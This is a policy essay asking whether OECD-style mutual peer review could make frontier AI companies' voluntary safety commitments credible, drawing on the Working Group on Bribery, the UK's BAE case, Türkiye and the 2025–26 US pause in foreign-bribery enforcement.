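# Can Mutual Peer Review Make Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments Credible?

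## What peer review is and what would make a voluntary commitment credible

Since 2023, companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have promised to test those models for severe dangers and to act on what they find. Governments have also made AI safety promises. Courts cannot enforce these promises where they are voluntary, so outsiders need another reason to believe them. Peer review might supply one. In a peer review, members of a group examine one another's conduct against shared standards, publish their findings, and later check whether the reviewed member acted on them. This is different from the refereeing of scientific papers, which is also called peer review. Governments have reviewed one another this way for more than sixty years, above all in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy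 democracies.

These AI companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with a few developers in Europe and Asia. Their main promise is usually a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will test for severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do when it finds them. Many have also pledged to let outside experts probe their models, to guard the models against theft and to publish some account of their test results. Governments tend to make vaguer promises, such as to support research on testing and to share what they learn.

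A voluntary commitment is credible if a breach would probably be discovered and would harm whoever made the commitment. Good intentions help, but outsiders can't see them.

### Peer review and its neighbours

Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study for the OECD's legal directorate, gives the usual definition of peer review. It defines it as the "systematic examination and assessment" of one state's performance by other states, to help that state make better policy, adopt best practices and meet established standards. Bao and Hall's *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions* quotes a fuller definition, which adds that the examination is non-adversarial and depends heavily on trust among the participants.

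*Background paper on peer review in financial integrity matters* (Carraro and Jongen, 2020) lists four things that Pagani also said every peer review needs: a decision or treaty clause that sets the review up, an agreed standard, designated reviewers, and a procedure. None of these requires the members to be states. The agreed standard is the difficult one for AI companies, because each company writes its own safety framework. Reviewers could judge each company against its own framework, much as OECD reviewers sometimes ask whether a country's measures fit its own policies, but a company with a weak framework would then pass easily.

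Peer review resembles three other kinds of check. In self-reporting, a party describes its own conduct, and no one else may question the description. A third-party audit brings in an independent body that is neither a competitor nor a fellow member. A regulator's inspector has legal powers, typically to demand documents or start proceedings that end in a fine. Peer reviewers have no such powers, and unlike the others, they take turns reviewing each other. As the OECD puts it, "Today's reviewers will be in the hot seat themselves tomorrow." The OECD offers this as a reason for members to feel fairly treated, but it could equally give reviewers a reason to go easy on each other.

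Real reviews mix these types, and most begin with a self-report. According to the OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), a chapter that draws on Pagani's study, the permanent secretariat, whose staff are not peers, usually does a large part of the work and often knows the subject best. AI companies that wanted to copy the method would need a similar staff that did not answer to any single company.

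### The stages of a review

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, whose members review each other's foreign aid, describes its procedure in unusual detail in *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023). The member under review fills in a self-assessment of its strengths and problems at least eight weeks before the reviewers visit its headquarters. Some of its partners also send in assessments. Two other members supply two reviewers each, all senior managers with at least ten years' experience, and secretariat staff complete the team. The team spends four or five days at headquarters and usually another three to five in a country that receives the member's aid, to see whether practice matches written policy.

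The secretariat then drafts a report, the reviewers go over it, and the reviewed member checks the facts. All committee members can read the draft from three weeks before their half-day meeting in Paris. At the meeting, the reviewers present their findings and the reviewed member responds, usually with a politician leading its delegation. A member that disagrees with a recommendation must say so there, in front of the other members. The stated purpose of this rule is to ensure that only objections the others find legitimate will count. After an editing session and final written approval, the OECD publishes the report.

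As follow-up, the member should send a response within six months stating what it intends to do. Two to three years after the meeting, the secretariat holds a mid-term review, for which the member sets out its action on each recommendation. The next full report has an annex that tracks the old recommendations. Other peer reviews use a follow-up report, in which the reviewed party shows what it did about each recommendation and the reviewers judge it.

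The aid committee's procedure gives the reviewed member a good deal of discretion. The member shortlists the countries that the team may visit, organises the visits, and can keep its self-assessment and its response private. The methodology describes the follow-up steps as "highly encouraged", not as required. This discretion suits an exercise meant to help a willing government, but it would be less suitable for a check on an unwilling company.

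Reviews differ most in who controls the final text. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery uses consensus minus one, which means that every member present, except the one under review, must agree to the report. The review of the United Nations Convention against Corruption gives the reviewed state a say over the wording. Carraro and Jongen write that only the executive summary is published automatically, that a little over half of reviewed states have released the full report, and that nobody systematically tracks progress afterwards. Bao and Hall trace these features to the negotiations, where one group of states opposed on-site visits, published reports and any role for civil society, and the other group compromised.

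The OECD's 2003 chapter calls undue influence by the reviewed country the greatest threat to a review's credibility, and concludes that the country must not be able to block approval of any part of the report. But the chapter also gives consensus as the general rule for approval, which allows the reviewed country to block the report unless a special rule excludes it from the decision.

### How a review might change conduct

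Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, distinguishes three ways a review can affect behaviour: transparency, pressure and learning.

Transparency matters most when keeping a promise puts a party at a disadvantage. If a government prosecutes its exporters for bribing foreign officials, they may lose contracts to firms whose governments don't. Each government would therefore rather let the others go first, a situation Jongen compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Regular reviews let each government see whether the others are keeping their word. Similarly, an AI company that delays releasing a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and it has little way of knowing how much testing the rival has done.

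Pressure comes from recommendations, private conversation, publicity and comparison with others. According to the OECD chapter, it works particularly well when reviewers can quantify performance and rank the parties. Its harsher form is naming and shaming, in which a party's failures are published so that peers, the public or markets put pressure on it. The chapter adds that the parties must have accepted clear rules beforehand, because otherwise the review turns into a diplomatic quarrel about places in the ranking.

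Learning covers the less dramatic effects. Reviewers clarify what a vague obligation requires, point out gaps, and carry methods from one member to another.

Comley (2007) argues in *Peer review in the context of regional integration* that pressure contributes very little to the effect of peer review. Comley, an Australian Treasury official, had been vice-chair of the OECD committee that reviews national economies. In Comley's account, people disagree because they hold different values, believe different facts, or have made an error of logic. Errors of logic seldom explain long policy disputes, and reviewers should respect differences in values. That leaves disagreements about facts, and persuading a government about facts is a form of learning. Pressing a country to do what it does not want to do therefore "rarely if ever works", unless the policy was in its interest all along. Comley allows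 that penalties might change the calculation, but they would also stop members from talking freely, which a review depends on.

This is an experienced insider's judgement, unsupported by measurements, and it treats a party's interests as fixed, but publicity can change them. A company that would otherwise skip a safety test may reconsider if a large customer is going to read about it. Comley also observes that peer review presupposes that each member gains when the others succeed, and that members withhold information if they fear someone will use it against them in another negotiation. These two points are harder to answer. Both apply with some force to AI companies, which compete for the same customers and so do not all gain when one of them succeeds, even though they may all suffer from one company's accident.

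Comley also describes how peer review can help reformers within the reviewed party without putting pressure on the party as a whole. Officials may already want a reform that powerful domestic interests are blocking, and an outside verdict strengthens their case. A safety team inside an AI company could use a critical report in the same way. But Comley warns that reviews by international organisations carry little weight in American politics and may even backfire. That warning was about governments, but it may also apply to AI companies, since most of the leading ones are American.

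### Why parties keep or break their word

Which of these processes matters depends on why parties comply, and Jongen sets out three accounts. In the enforcement account, parties comply when they judge that complying serves them better than breaching. In the management account, most breaches are inadvertent and happen because the party lacks money or staff, or because the obligation is too vague to follow. In the constructivist account, parties comply when they accept a norm as legitimate, which they can come to do through long contact with others who accept it.

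Suppose an AI company releases a model without the test report it had promised. A rival may have been about to launch, and the company judged that nobody would mind. Exposure and penalties address that problem. Or the company may have had too few people to finish the tests, or a framework that never said when the report was due. Help and clearer wording address those problems, and punishment may do harm. Or its staff may have stopped thinking of such reports as something a responsible company owes the public, and only persuasion can change that. Jongen notes that several scholars treat these three explanations as complementary. A review that both exposes failures and offers advice can address more than one of them.

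It is hard to show that a review caused a reform, because the government may have planned it anyway and several bodies often review the same anti-corruption laws at once. Jongen therefore asked participants in the bribery group what effects they thought it had. They thought the group was good at producing all three processes, but less good at turning them into compliance where political will was missing.

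It also matters what reviewers count as success. A government can sign a convention against foreign bribery, for example. It can then pass a law that makes such bribery a crime, which Jongen calls implementation. Compliance begins when prosecutors open cases and courts impose penalties. Effectiveness would mean that companies pay fewer bribes, and nobody has reliable figures for that. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, similarly distinguishes technical compliance, which is having the required rules on paper, from effectiveness, which is getting the results the rules are meant to produce.

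For frontier AI, the steps are announcing a commitment, writing a safety framework, running the tests and acting on the results, and, finally, fewer people coming to harm. The first two steps produce public documents, but most of the third happens inside the company. The last may be almost impossible to measure, because the disasters that the frameworks address are expected to be very rare, so a year without one proves little about whether the frameworks work.

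### Two tests of a promise

On the enforcement account, the credibility of a voluntary commitment depends on whether others would discover a breach and whether the breach would cost the party anything. Let *g* be what a party gains by breaking its promise, *p* the probability that others find out, and *c* the cost to the party if they do. A party that weighs only costs and gains will keep its promise when *p* × *c* is greater than *g*. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by skipping a test and releasing early. If the breach is certain to be discovered, any cost above $100 million will deter the company, but if the chance of discovery is one in ten, the cost has to exceed $1 billion.

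Peer review mainly raises *p*, the chance that a broken promise is discovered. How much it does so depends on its design: whether the promise is specific enough for a breach to be clear, whether reviewers see internal evidence or only published papers, whether they are competent to judge it, and whether the reviewed party can edit or suppress the result. The penalty for being caught has to come mostly from outside the review. The OECD says outright that countries face no sanctions for ignoring the recommendations of its aid reviews. Embarrassment in front of peers is a real penalty for some officials, but a company with $100 million at stake will probably want to know how its customers, investors and governments would respond to the report.

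The arithmetic does not apply to every company. A company that breaks a promise because it has too few evaluators did not calculate that breaking it was worthwhile, and a larger penalty won't give it more evaluators. Discovering the broken promise still helps, because it shows what the company is missing.

### Soft law and binding treaties

Soft law consists of agreed rules or recommendations that are not legally binding. The vast majority of the OECD's legal instruments are soft law, though the organisation says its members are strongly committed to carrying them out. Soft law can appeal to states because it intrudes less on their sovereignty, adapts more easily to domestic policy and leaves room to experiment (Edwards, 2013, *Can economic surveillance make a difference*). Voluntary AI commitments appeal to companies for much the same reasons.

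Some of the best-known peer reviews, however, monitor binding treaties rather than soft law. The OECD's bribery group checks compliance with a convention whose Article 12 obliges the parties to run a programme of systematic follow-up, and the United Nations review also rests on a binding convention. The reviewers' recommendations have no legal force, but a government that ignores a critical report may still be in breach of a treaty it ratified. When such a review succeeds, some of the credit may belong to the treaty, so the result does not automatically carry over to an AI company's voluntary promise. Failures carry over more easily, because if reviewers cannot hold a government to a treaty, they will probably find it even harder to hold a company to a policy that it can rewrite whenever it likes.

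## The OECD Working Group on Bribery: how it works and what it has achieved

The OECD Working Group on Bribery probably runs the strictest peer review among governments. Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, has called it the "gold standard" of monitoring. This makes it a useful test because, as Jongen argues, if the group has trouble getting governments to comply, other anti-corruption reviews most likely do too.

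### A binding treaty that peers monitor

Until the late 1990s, companies in many rich countries could bribe a foreign minister to win a contract without breaking any law at home. The United States had restricted such payments by its companies since 1977, but many European governments tolerated them and even encouraged them with tax benefits. After years of American lobbying, governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997. It requires each party to make bribing foreign officials a crime, to investigate allegations seriously and to hold both companies and individuals liable.

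Governments needed a treaty because few wanted to act alone and see their exporters lose contracts. If they all prosecute bribery, no exporter pays bribes and the better bid has a fair chance. Each government may prefer that to a contest of bribes, but it still has a reason to look away when its own exporter pays them. This prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if everyone complies, but each party gains more by leaving compliance to the others. Article 5 of the Convention addresses this temptation by forbidding prosecutors to consider the national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the company involved.

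The Convention has 46 parties, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*: all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Russia. Ukraine completed the legal steps to join in December 2026 (Mukhina, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*, 2026). China and India are not parties, so exporters from countries that enforce the Convention still compete with some firms from countries outside it.

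The Convention is legally binding, but its monitoring relies on peers. The Working Group consists of officials from the parties, and it cannot fine a country or take it to court. However, no party can opt out of the reviews. When the OECD's governing council suspended Russia from the group in April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it left the monitoring of Russia in place. By contrast, a company that had volunteered for peer review could leave as soon as the questions became uncomfortable.

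### From the questionnaire to the published report

The reviews come in four phases (OECD, 2024). In Phase 1, examiners use a questionnaire, without visiting the country, to check whether its laws meet the Convention's standard. In Phase 2, they visit the country to examine how it applies those laws. Phase 3, which the group adopted in December 2009, began a permanent cycle of shorter reviews focused on enforcement and on weaknesses left over from Phase 2. Phase 4, which started in March 2016, keeps the focus on enforcement and adds questions tailored to each country. A country can do well in Phase 1 with good legal drafting alone, but from Phase 3 onwards it also needs investigations and court cases.

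Under the OECD's (2023) guide to Phase 4, two countries lead each review and normally send two experts each. Where possible, one lead country has a similar legal system to the country under review, and one took part in that country's previous review. The lead countries should also try to include a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. Every party helps examine two others over a full cycle.

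After the country answers a long questionnaire, the team visits for two to four days. The government must make available every official the team asks to meet. The team also hears from companies, campaigners, judges and members of parliament, and compares their answers with those of the ministries. Government representatives may sit in on meetings with outsiders as long as they don't intervene, though their presence presumably makes some outsiders careful about what they say.

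A country does not have to disclose information protected by its own laws, such as confidential details of an ongoing case. If it withholds something, it must discuss alternatives with the team, such as an oral account or a version without names. A review of AI companies would face the same problem with trade secrets and security-sensitive test results. The problem would probably be worse because the reviewers would come from competitors.

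Drafting works much as it does in the OECD's aid reviews. If the examiners disagree with each other or with the secretariat, the draft must record the disagreement so the full group can settle it. The group meets in Paris four times a year and gives each report three readings. At the second reading, it also decides whether the country's failings call for extra measures.

The group adopts the report by consensus minus one, so the reviewed country can have its objections printed in the report but cannot block it. In principle, any other country still could, including a close ally acting on the reviewed country's behalf. Decisions outside the reviews, such as whether to admit a new party, need everyone's agreement.

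The OECD publishes the report and a press release soon after the third reading. The country then has two months to publish the summary and recommendations in its own language on a government website. Delegates care about this publicity. One told Jongen that they sometimes spend more time negotiating the wording of the press release than the wording of the report.

If the group finds that a country has not implemented the Convention adequately, it can order a repeat review, labelled "bis", and even a third, labelled "ter". These reviews take many officials in several ministries away from their normal work. One delegate told Jongen that a repeat review would be "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". In several cases, the threat of such measures alone led governments to make at least a minimal effort.

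### What the group does when a country fails to act

Within two years of the report, the country must answer every recommendation in writing and explain any inaction. The examiners propose a verdict on each answer, and the full group decides whether the country has implemented the recommendation fully, partly or not at all. The OECD publishes the group's conclusions as a cover note to the country's answers.

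For countries that keep failing, the OECD's guide lists eleven measures. The first nine run roughly from mild to severe:

| Measure | What the group does |
|---|---|
| Expedited reporting | Demands frequent progress reports, if need be one for every meeting |
| Monitoring sub-group | Assigns a few members to follow the country's progress |
| Letter from the chair | Writes to the responsible minister |
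| Diplomatic engagement | Asks the country's ambassador to attend a meeting |
| Action plan | Has the country draft a plan of reforms, and judges whether it is good enough |
| Technical mission | Sends a team to discuss the problems and possible solutions |
| High-level mission | Sends its chair and several heads of delegation to meet ministers |
| Public statement | Publishes its concern and asks for prompt action |
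| Due diligence warning | Announces that companies from the country may need closer checks |
| High-priority recommendation | Lists a neglected recommendation online until the country acts on it |
| Suspension of the next phase | Publicly holds the country back from its next review phase |

The group can apply these measures in any order and can invent others, but it can issue a due diligence warning only after the country has received a confidential warning at a meeting. Most of the measures put pressure on officials and ministers. A due diligence warning is addressed to banks and trading partners, who may then demand extra checks from every exporter in the country, including the honest ones. Of all the measures, it comes closest to imposing a financial cost for breaking a promise, which peer review usually lacks.

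The group used several of the milder measures at a single meeting in March 2025, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). Norway had submitted an additional follow-up report, and the group found only limited progress on key recommendations. It asked Norway to report again in March 2027 on new legislation, guidelines for prosecutors, enforcement and the capacity of Økokrim, the country's economic crime unit, and agreed to write to the minister of justice. Spain presented its regular two-year report, with mixed results. It must report again in March 2027 on selected recommendations and every year on its enforcement, and the group was also due to send Spain's justice minister a letter of concern.

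Denmark had not met a more basic requirement, because its one-year and two-year reports were both late. The Danish delegates apologised and reaffirmed their country's commitment, and the group invited Denmark's ambassador to the June meeting. The group judged Poland's action plan insufficient and gave the country until June to produce a new one with specific actions and dates. Hungary's revised plan satisfied the members assigned to monitor it.

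Denmark and Norway regularly rank among the least corrupt countries in the world. But keeping a country's officials honest is evidently a different task from prosecuting its exporters for bribing foreign officials, and a good general reputation is weak evidence that a country does the latter. The same caution may apply to an AI company with a reputation for taking safety seriously.

The follow-up procedure detected these failures, even a late report, because a permanent staff kept track of the countries' deadlines. But it is slow. Norway and Spain each got two more years, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

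### Britain and the dropped BAE inquiry

Britain ratified the Convention in 1998 but kept its old bribery laws, which made it very difficult to prosecute a company. According to The Corner House's *Backgrounder to OECD evaluation of UK's record on combating bribery*, the group recommended a comprehensive new statute in October 2002 and again in 2003 and 2005. The British authorities prepared a draft but could not say when parliament would have time for it.

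In December 2006, the government and the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, dropped an investigation into the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems over Al Yamamah, a defence contract with Saudi Arabia. Britain cited national and international security. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention bars countries from letting economic interests or relations with another state influence such decisions, but it does not mention security, so Britain could argue that it had complied.

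In March 2007, the OECD (2007) announced that the Working Group had "serious concerns" about whether the decision was consistent with the Convention. The group also noted that Britain had still not prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery or passed the law that the earlier reports recommended. It ordered a repeat review, with a visit within a year, to cover the missing law and the issues that the BAE case had raised.

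Meanwhile, two campaign groups, the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) and The Corner House, challenged the decision in the British courts. The High Court ruled it unlawful in April 2008, but the House of Lords overturned that ruling in July, which left no remedy under British law. The Lords held that the director of the Serious Fraud Office had exercised a lawful discretion (CAAT, *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation*, 2008).

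The group adopted its repeat review of Britain in October 2008. The OECD (2008) described the members as "disappointed and seriously concerned". In the ten years since ratification, Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for bribery, although it had convicted its first individual a month earlier. The group again asked for a modern bribery law and effective corporate liability. It also wanted to stop the attorney general, a member of the government, from giving the Serious Fraud Office instructions about individual cases. Britain had to submit quarterly written reports on its legislation. The group warned that uncertainty about British law might lead commercial partners and development banks to apply "increased due diligence" to British companies.

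Five months later, on 25 March 2009, the government published the Bribery Bill. Transparency International UK welcomed it as important "if long overdue" (*TI-UK urges speedy enactment of new anti-corruption law*, 2009). The bill became the Bribery Act 2010.

Jongen credits the group's threat against British companies with the complete overhaul of the law, but also cites the Act as an example of what a scandal can achieve. Jongen calls it a threat to "blacklist" the companies, which is stronger than the OECD's own wording. The dates are consistent with both peer pressure and the scandal contributing. From 2002 to 2006, the group had good arguments but no scandal, and got only a draft law. After the BAE decision, Britain had a scandal, a court case and a repeat review under way, yet the government took more than two years to publish a bill. It did so soon after the group threatened to involve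 banks and trading partners.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five months is a short time for drafting a major statute and the work had probably begun before the threat. The group also might not have ordered a repeat review without the scandal. The reviews clearly did contribute a detailed list of what was wrong with British law. Jongen sees this as a general strength of peer review, because when a scandal breaks, the reviewers have already identified the gaps and reformers in government have solutions they can use at once. One delegate told Jongen that all they had to do was "hope for a large foreign bribery scandal". Germany also stepped up enforcement after a scandal, at the electronics company Siemens.

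A peer review of AI companies might similarly have recommendations ready after an accident. That is good enough for a bribery scandal, but it would be little comfort after some of the disasters that safety frameworks address, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus.

Türkiye has received much the same treatment as Britain, with much less effect. It joined the Convention in 2000 and had already undergone a repeat review by 2009. The OECD's *Türkiye's foreign bribery enforcement remains poor and needs urgent overhaul* (2024) reported that the country had never held any person or company liable for foreign bribery and had not investigated most of the allegations. Türkiye had raised its fines for companies and extended liability to state-owned enterprises, but no court had applied either change in a foreign bribery case. The Working Group also found that judges and prosecutors had become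 less independent, a problem that new laws alone will not fix.

In its 2026 follow-up, the group found that Türkiye had implemented 10 of its 71 recommendations fully, 12 partly and 49 not at all. These figures come from the Middle East Forum's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development Slams Turkey's Lack of Foreign Bribery*, an article by a journalist highly critical of the Turkish government. On 9 July 2026 the group then issued a due diligence warning, a step it had earlier threatened to take against Britain. *Turkey gets rare OECD due-diligence warning over long-term anti-bribery failings* (Boguslawski, 2026) described such warnings as uncommon. The OECD (2026) cited, among other reasons, "no meaningful efforts" to investigate or prosecute allegations. The warning stays in force until the group decides that Türkiye has dealt with the problems.

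It is too early to know whether the warning will work. But 26 years of membership, including a repeat review and several critical reports, produced no convictions. Britain was easier to persuade, perhaps because its government already accepted in principle that it needed a new law.

Other countries have responded without a public threat. According to the OECD's *Latvia has improved its foreign bribery frameworks and enforcement* (2026), Latvia acted on recommendations from its 2019 review by strengthening its bribery offence, raising fines and widening whistleblower protection. It has since sanctioned two companies and put two more on trial. Latvia also overhauled its money laundering controls in recent years, so the bribery group was probably not the only source of pressure.

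### What the participants think

In 2015 Jongen sent a questionnaire to 192 people, almost everyone who had recently taken part in the group. Replies came from 66 national delegates and eight OECD staff, 74 people in total. Jongen also conducted 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020, 15 of them with delegates.

About 84% of respondents agreed that without the group they would find it difficult to learn what other countries were doing about foreign bribery. A large majority (76.1%) said that the group exerted peer pressure on states to a large extent or completely, but only 51.4% said the same of public pressure. Nine in ten of those who answered the question felt under pressure themselves to act on the group's recommendations. Delegates described tense meetings and nervousness before their own country's review.

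Peer pressure falls on the officials who attend the meetings, but other people make most of the decisions. One delegate explained that the justice ministry tends to cooperate because it has to attend the meetings, while the finance ministry is much more distant. Another had told the government about a negative report, and "it hardly caused a stir". In several countries foreign bribery had become a lower priority, partly because voters don't see themselves as its victims. This is why Jongen gives so much weight to political will in the conclusions.

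A shortage of investigators and money also held enforcement back. Jongen does not treat this shortage as a separate explanation, because a government that cared more about enforcement could often have found the staff.

The same gap could easily exist inside an AI company. The people who know enough to review a rival's safety tests mostly work on safety teams, but executives decide when to release a model. A review that embarrassed only the safety team would put pressure on the people who least needed it.

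Jongen surveyed people who run the reviews and may want to think well of them, and fewer than four in ten replied. The survey left out ministers, companies and campaigners, and it predates Phase 4. These limits mostly weaken the favourable findings, because the same people have no evident reason to exaggerate when they admit in interviews that their work often fails to change what governments do.

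### Prosecutions and actual bribery

The OECD also collects national enforcement figures. By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. They had imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative and civil proceedings. This is a real change, because many of these governments had tolerated such bribes before the Convention, but it is modest. Over 26 years and 46 parties, 752 individuals averages fewer than one a year per party.

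The cases are unevenly spread. Sixteen parties have never reported a conviction or sanction of any kind for foreign bribery. In an earlier OECD count, which Jongen cites, 21 of the then 44 parties had no concluded case. The number without a case has probably fallen, although the two counts may use different definitions. But few countries prosecute foreign bribery regularly. Jongen also cites Transparency International's finding that the number actively enforcing the Convention fell from seven to four between 2018 and 2020.

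The pace of criminal sanctions against individuals has also slowed, from roughly 30 new sanctions a year between 1999 and 2021 to around 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Enforcement against companies accounts for much of the growth since 2021, which the OECD links to wider use of settlements that avoid a trial. More criminal proceedings are under way, but the number of investigations has stayed about the same, so there is no sign of a coming surge. All these figures end before February 2025, when the United States, which had lobbied for the Convention, paused enforcement of its foreign bribery law.

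A fall in new sanctions could mean that governments are trying less hard, that cases have become more complicated, or that companies are paying fewer bribes, and prosecution figures can't show which.

Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky tried to measure bribery itself. Their survey experiment in Vietnam, published in 2018, compared multinationals subject to the Convention with multinationals from countries that had not signed it. Jongen, who cites the study as a rare exception in a field with little data, reports that the companies subject to the Convention showed less bribery. All the companies were operating in Vietnam, so differences between host countries cannot explain the result. This is the best available evidence that the Convention changed companies' behavior as well as national laws.

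The experiment cannot separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of the peer reviews. A company from a signatory country is subject to a criminal law at home, and the reviews make prosecutors more likely to use it.

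## The United States pauses foreign-bribery enforcement, 2025 to 2026

Britain and Türkiye were slow to do what the Convention required. The United States had done more than any other country to create the Convention and led the other members in enforcing it, but in February 2025 it stopped opening new foreign-bribery cases. This was backsliding, which means weakening or dropping a commitment, or its enforcement, after making or meeting it. The pause tested what the other members could do when the country they most needed backslid.

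### A model member

The Working Group finished its Phase 4 review of the United States in October 2020. American authorities had convicted or sanctioned 174 companies and 115 individuals for foreign bribery and related offences between September 2010 and July 2019, according to the OECD's *With its strong enforcement record the United States confirms its leading role* (2020). The group commended this "significant upward trend". American agencies valued the praise enough to publicize it, and a release on the U.S. Department of Commerce website mentioned the group's applause for the country's "sustained and outstanding commitment".

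The group also made nine recommendations. Two years later, it judged that the United States had implemented five fully, three partly and one not at all. The unimplemented one would have required lawyers, accountants and trust companies to help detect money laundering, and a bill to do this had passed only one house of Congress. The OECD (2022) also reported that, since the review, the Justice Department had resolved cases against at least 11 companies, which agreed to pay at least $4.7 billion, including sums credited to other authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and can bring civil cases, had taken at least 13 enforcement actions.

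Some of the group's verdicts were generous. For example, it had asked the SEC to consider consolidating its guidance on how companies earn credit for cooperating. The group rated this recommendation "fully implemented" after the SEC considered the change and decided against it.

More seriously, none of the nine recommendations dealt with whether enforcement would survive a change of president. They covered whistleblowers, repeat offenders and the publication of settlements, among other things. The group had asked Britain to stop a government minister from instructing prosecutors about individual cases, but the nine recommendations to the United States included nothing similar. The reviewers accurately described the country's good record, but that record didn't bind the next government. Reviewers of an AI company could make the same mistake if they examined how well it had tested its models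 but not how easily its executives could cancel the tests.

### The order and the reply

On 10 February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors were to open no new FCPA cases for 180 days (Drew, Segall and Sawyer, 2026). In the meantime, the Justice Department had to review its existing cases and write new guidelines.

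The administration said that enforcement put American companies at a competitive disadvantage and so harmed national security. The complaint has some merit, since many parties to the Convention rarely prosecute anyone, and China and India have not joined. The same complaint had once led American officials to seek the treaty in order to raise other countries' standards to their own. The new administration relaxed the American standard instead.

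Three former chairs of the Working Group and three former general counsels of the OECD replied in a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi on 13 February. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2025* (2025), they also wanted "an even playing field" but thought the United States should resume vigorous enforcement and press other countries to do the same. They pointed out that the law also covers foreign companies that list shares in New York or use American banks. Half of the companies in American foreign-bribery cases from 2015 to 2024 were foreign, so a pause would help some of the competitors the administration was worried about. The former officials also warned that American companies would lose a good excuse for refusing to pay bribes, and that other countries' prosecutors might look at them more closely.

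The Justice Department ended the pause after four months, two months early. On 9 June, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to focus on bribery that involved drug cartels or other international criminal groups, harmed identifiable American companies, threatened national security, or showed clear corrupt intent by individuals.

Just Security's *A Year Later*, written by the official who coordinated American anti-corruption policy abroad from 2022 to 2024, is highly critical of the administration, but it accepts that new administrations usually set enforcement priorities and that the ones in the new guidelines left room for significant investigations. It is harder to say whether the guidelines are compatible with Article 5 of the Convention, which bars national economic interests from influencing enforcement decisions. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) notes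 that other parties to the Convention could call the guidelines a breach. A prosecutor who asks whether a bribe cost an American company money seems to be considering something that Article 5 rules out. The administration can answer that no prosecutor has the staff to pursue every case, and that the law itself has not changed.

### Fewer cases and fewer prosecutors

The department ended about half of its active foreign-bribery investigations as a result of its review, according to Just Security. It also released four companies early from agreements that had let them avoid prosecution in return for penalties and better conduct. In three of those cases, the department cited the companies' good compliance in its court filings and did not mention Trump's order, so the pause may not explain every early release.

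The team that brings these cases also shrank. Goudsward, Lynch and Prentice reported for Reuters that it had fallen from 32 prosecutors in January 2025 to about 15 while the review was under way. Three more announced in June 2026 that they were leaving, although the department advertised for replacements the same month.

Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) counts two corporate cases that the Justice Department resolved in 2025, the fewest in many years, while Just Security counts three. The insurer Liberty Mutual gave up almost $4.7 million in profits, and the department declined to prosecute it. A Guatemalan subsidiary of the telecommunications company Millicom agreed to pay $118 million. Both investigations had begun before Trump returned to office, so they are little evidence of how many new ones the department was opening.

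Civil enforcement stopped altogether. The SEC listed no foreign-bribery actions for 2025, the first year without any since 1999, Jaeger found in the trade publication *Compliance Week*. It had brought no new actions by mid-July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The Working Group had once singled out the SEC's protections and rewards for whistleblowers as good practice. But the SEC made only one whistleblower award in the six months to March 2026, down from 11 in the same months a year earlier, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026). Those awards cover every kind of securities violation, so they are only indirect evidence about bribery.

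American enforcement had become much weaker by mid-2026, but it had not disappeared. Prosecutors kept pursuing individuals. A jury convicted Carl Zaglin, the head of a company in Georgia, of bribing Honduran officials to win police contracts, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. But in May 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, whom it had accused of taking part in a bribery scheme worth roughly $265 million. When the judge demanded a better explanation, the department replied that India could handle the matter better than American prosecutors could. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) describes this exchange and a new three-year agreement with Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company that had violated the anti-bribery law.

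Nobody knows yet whether American companies are paying more bribes. The Just Security article reports, anecdotally, that some companies said foreign officials were asking for bribes more often. Compliance staff pointed out that prosecutors have five years to bring a case, so a later administration could punish bribes paid under this one. That gives careful companies a reason to keep their controls. A company that complies only under an immediate threat of prosecution may take the risk, and it now has less reason to report its own misconduct. The American system had relied heavily on such reports. Two of the three corporate resolutions that Just Security counts for 2025 came from reports companies made in earlier years.

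### How the other members responded

The Working Group could act before its next scheduled review because it can impose extra measures at any time. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *Interactive Dashboard to Monitor Implementation of OECD Foreign Bribery Convention Launched* (2025) describes the group's public dashboard, which covers measures that respond to concerns from outside the regular reviews. Transparency International (2025) wrote to the group on 19 February to express deep concern about the order and ask members to address it.

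The group discussed the order at its meeting of 11 to 14 March. The OECD's public record of the discussion is three sentences long. The United States gave an oral update on the order, other parties expressed concern about its "potential implications for implementation of the Convention", and the group invited the United States to report back in June. The Justice Department did not attend, according to Just Security, although its prosecutors were the subject of the discussion.

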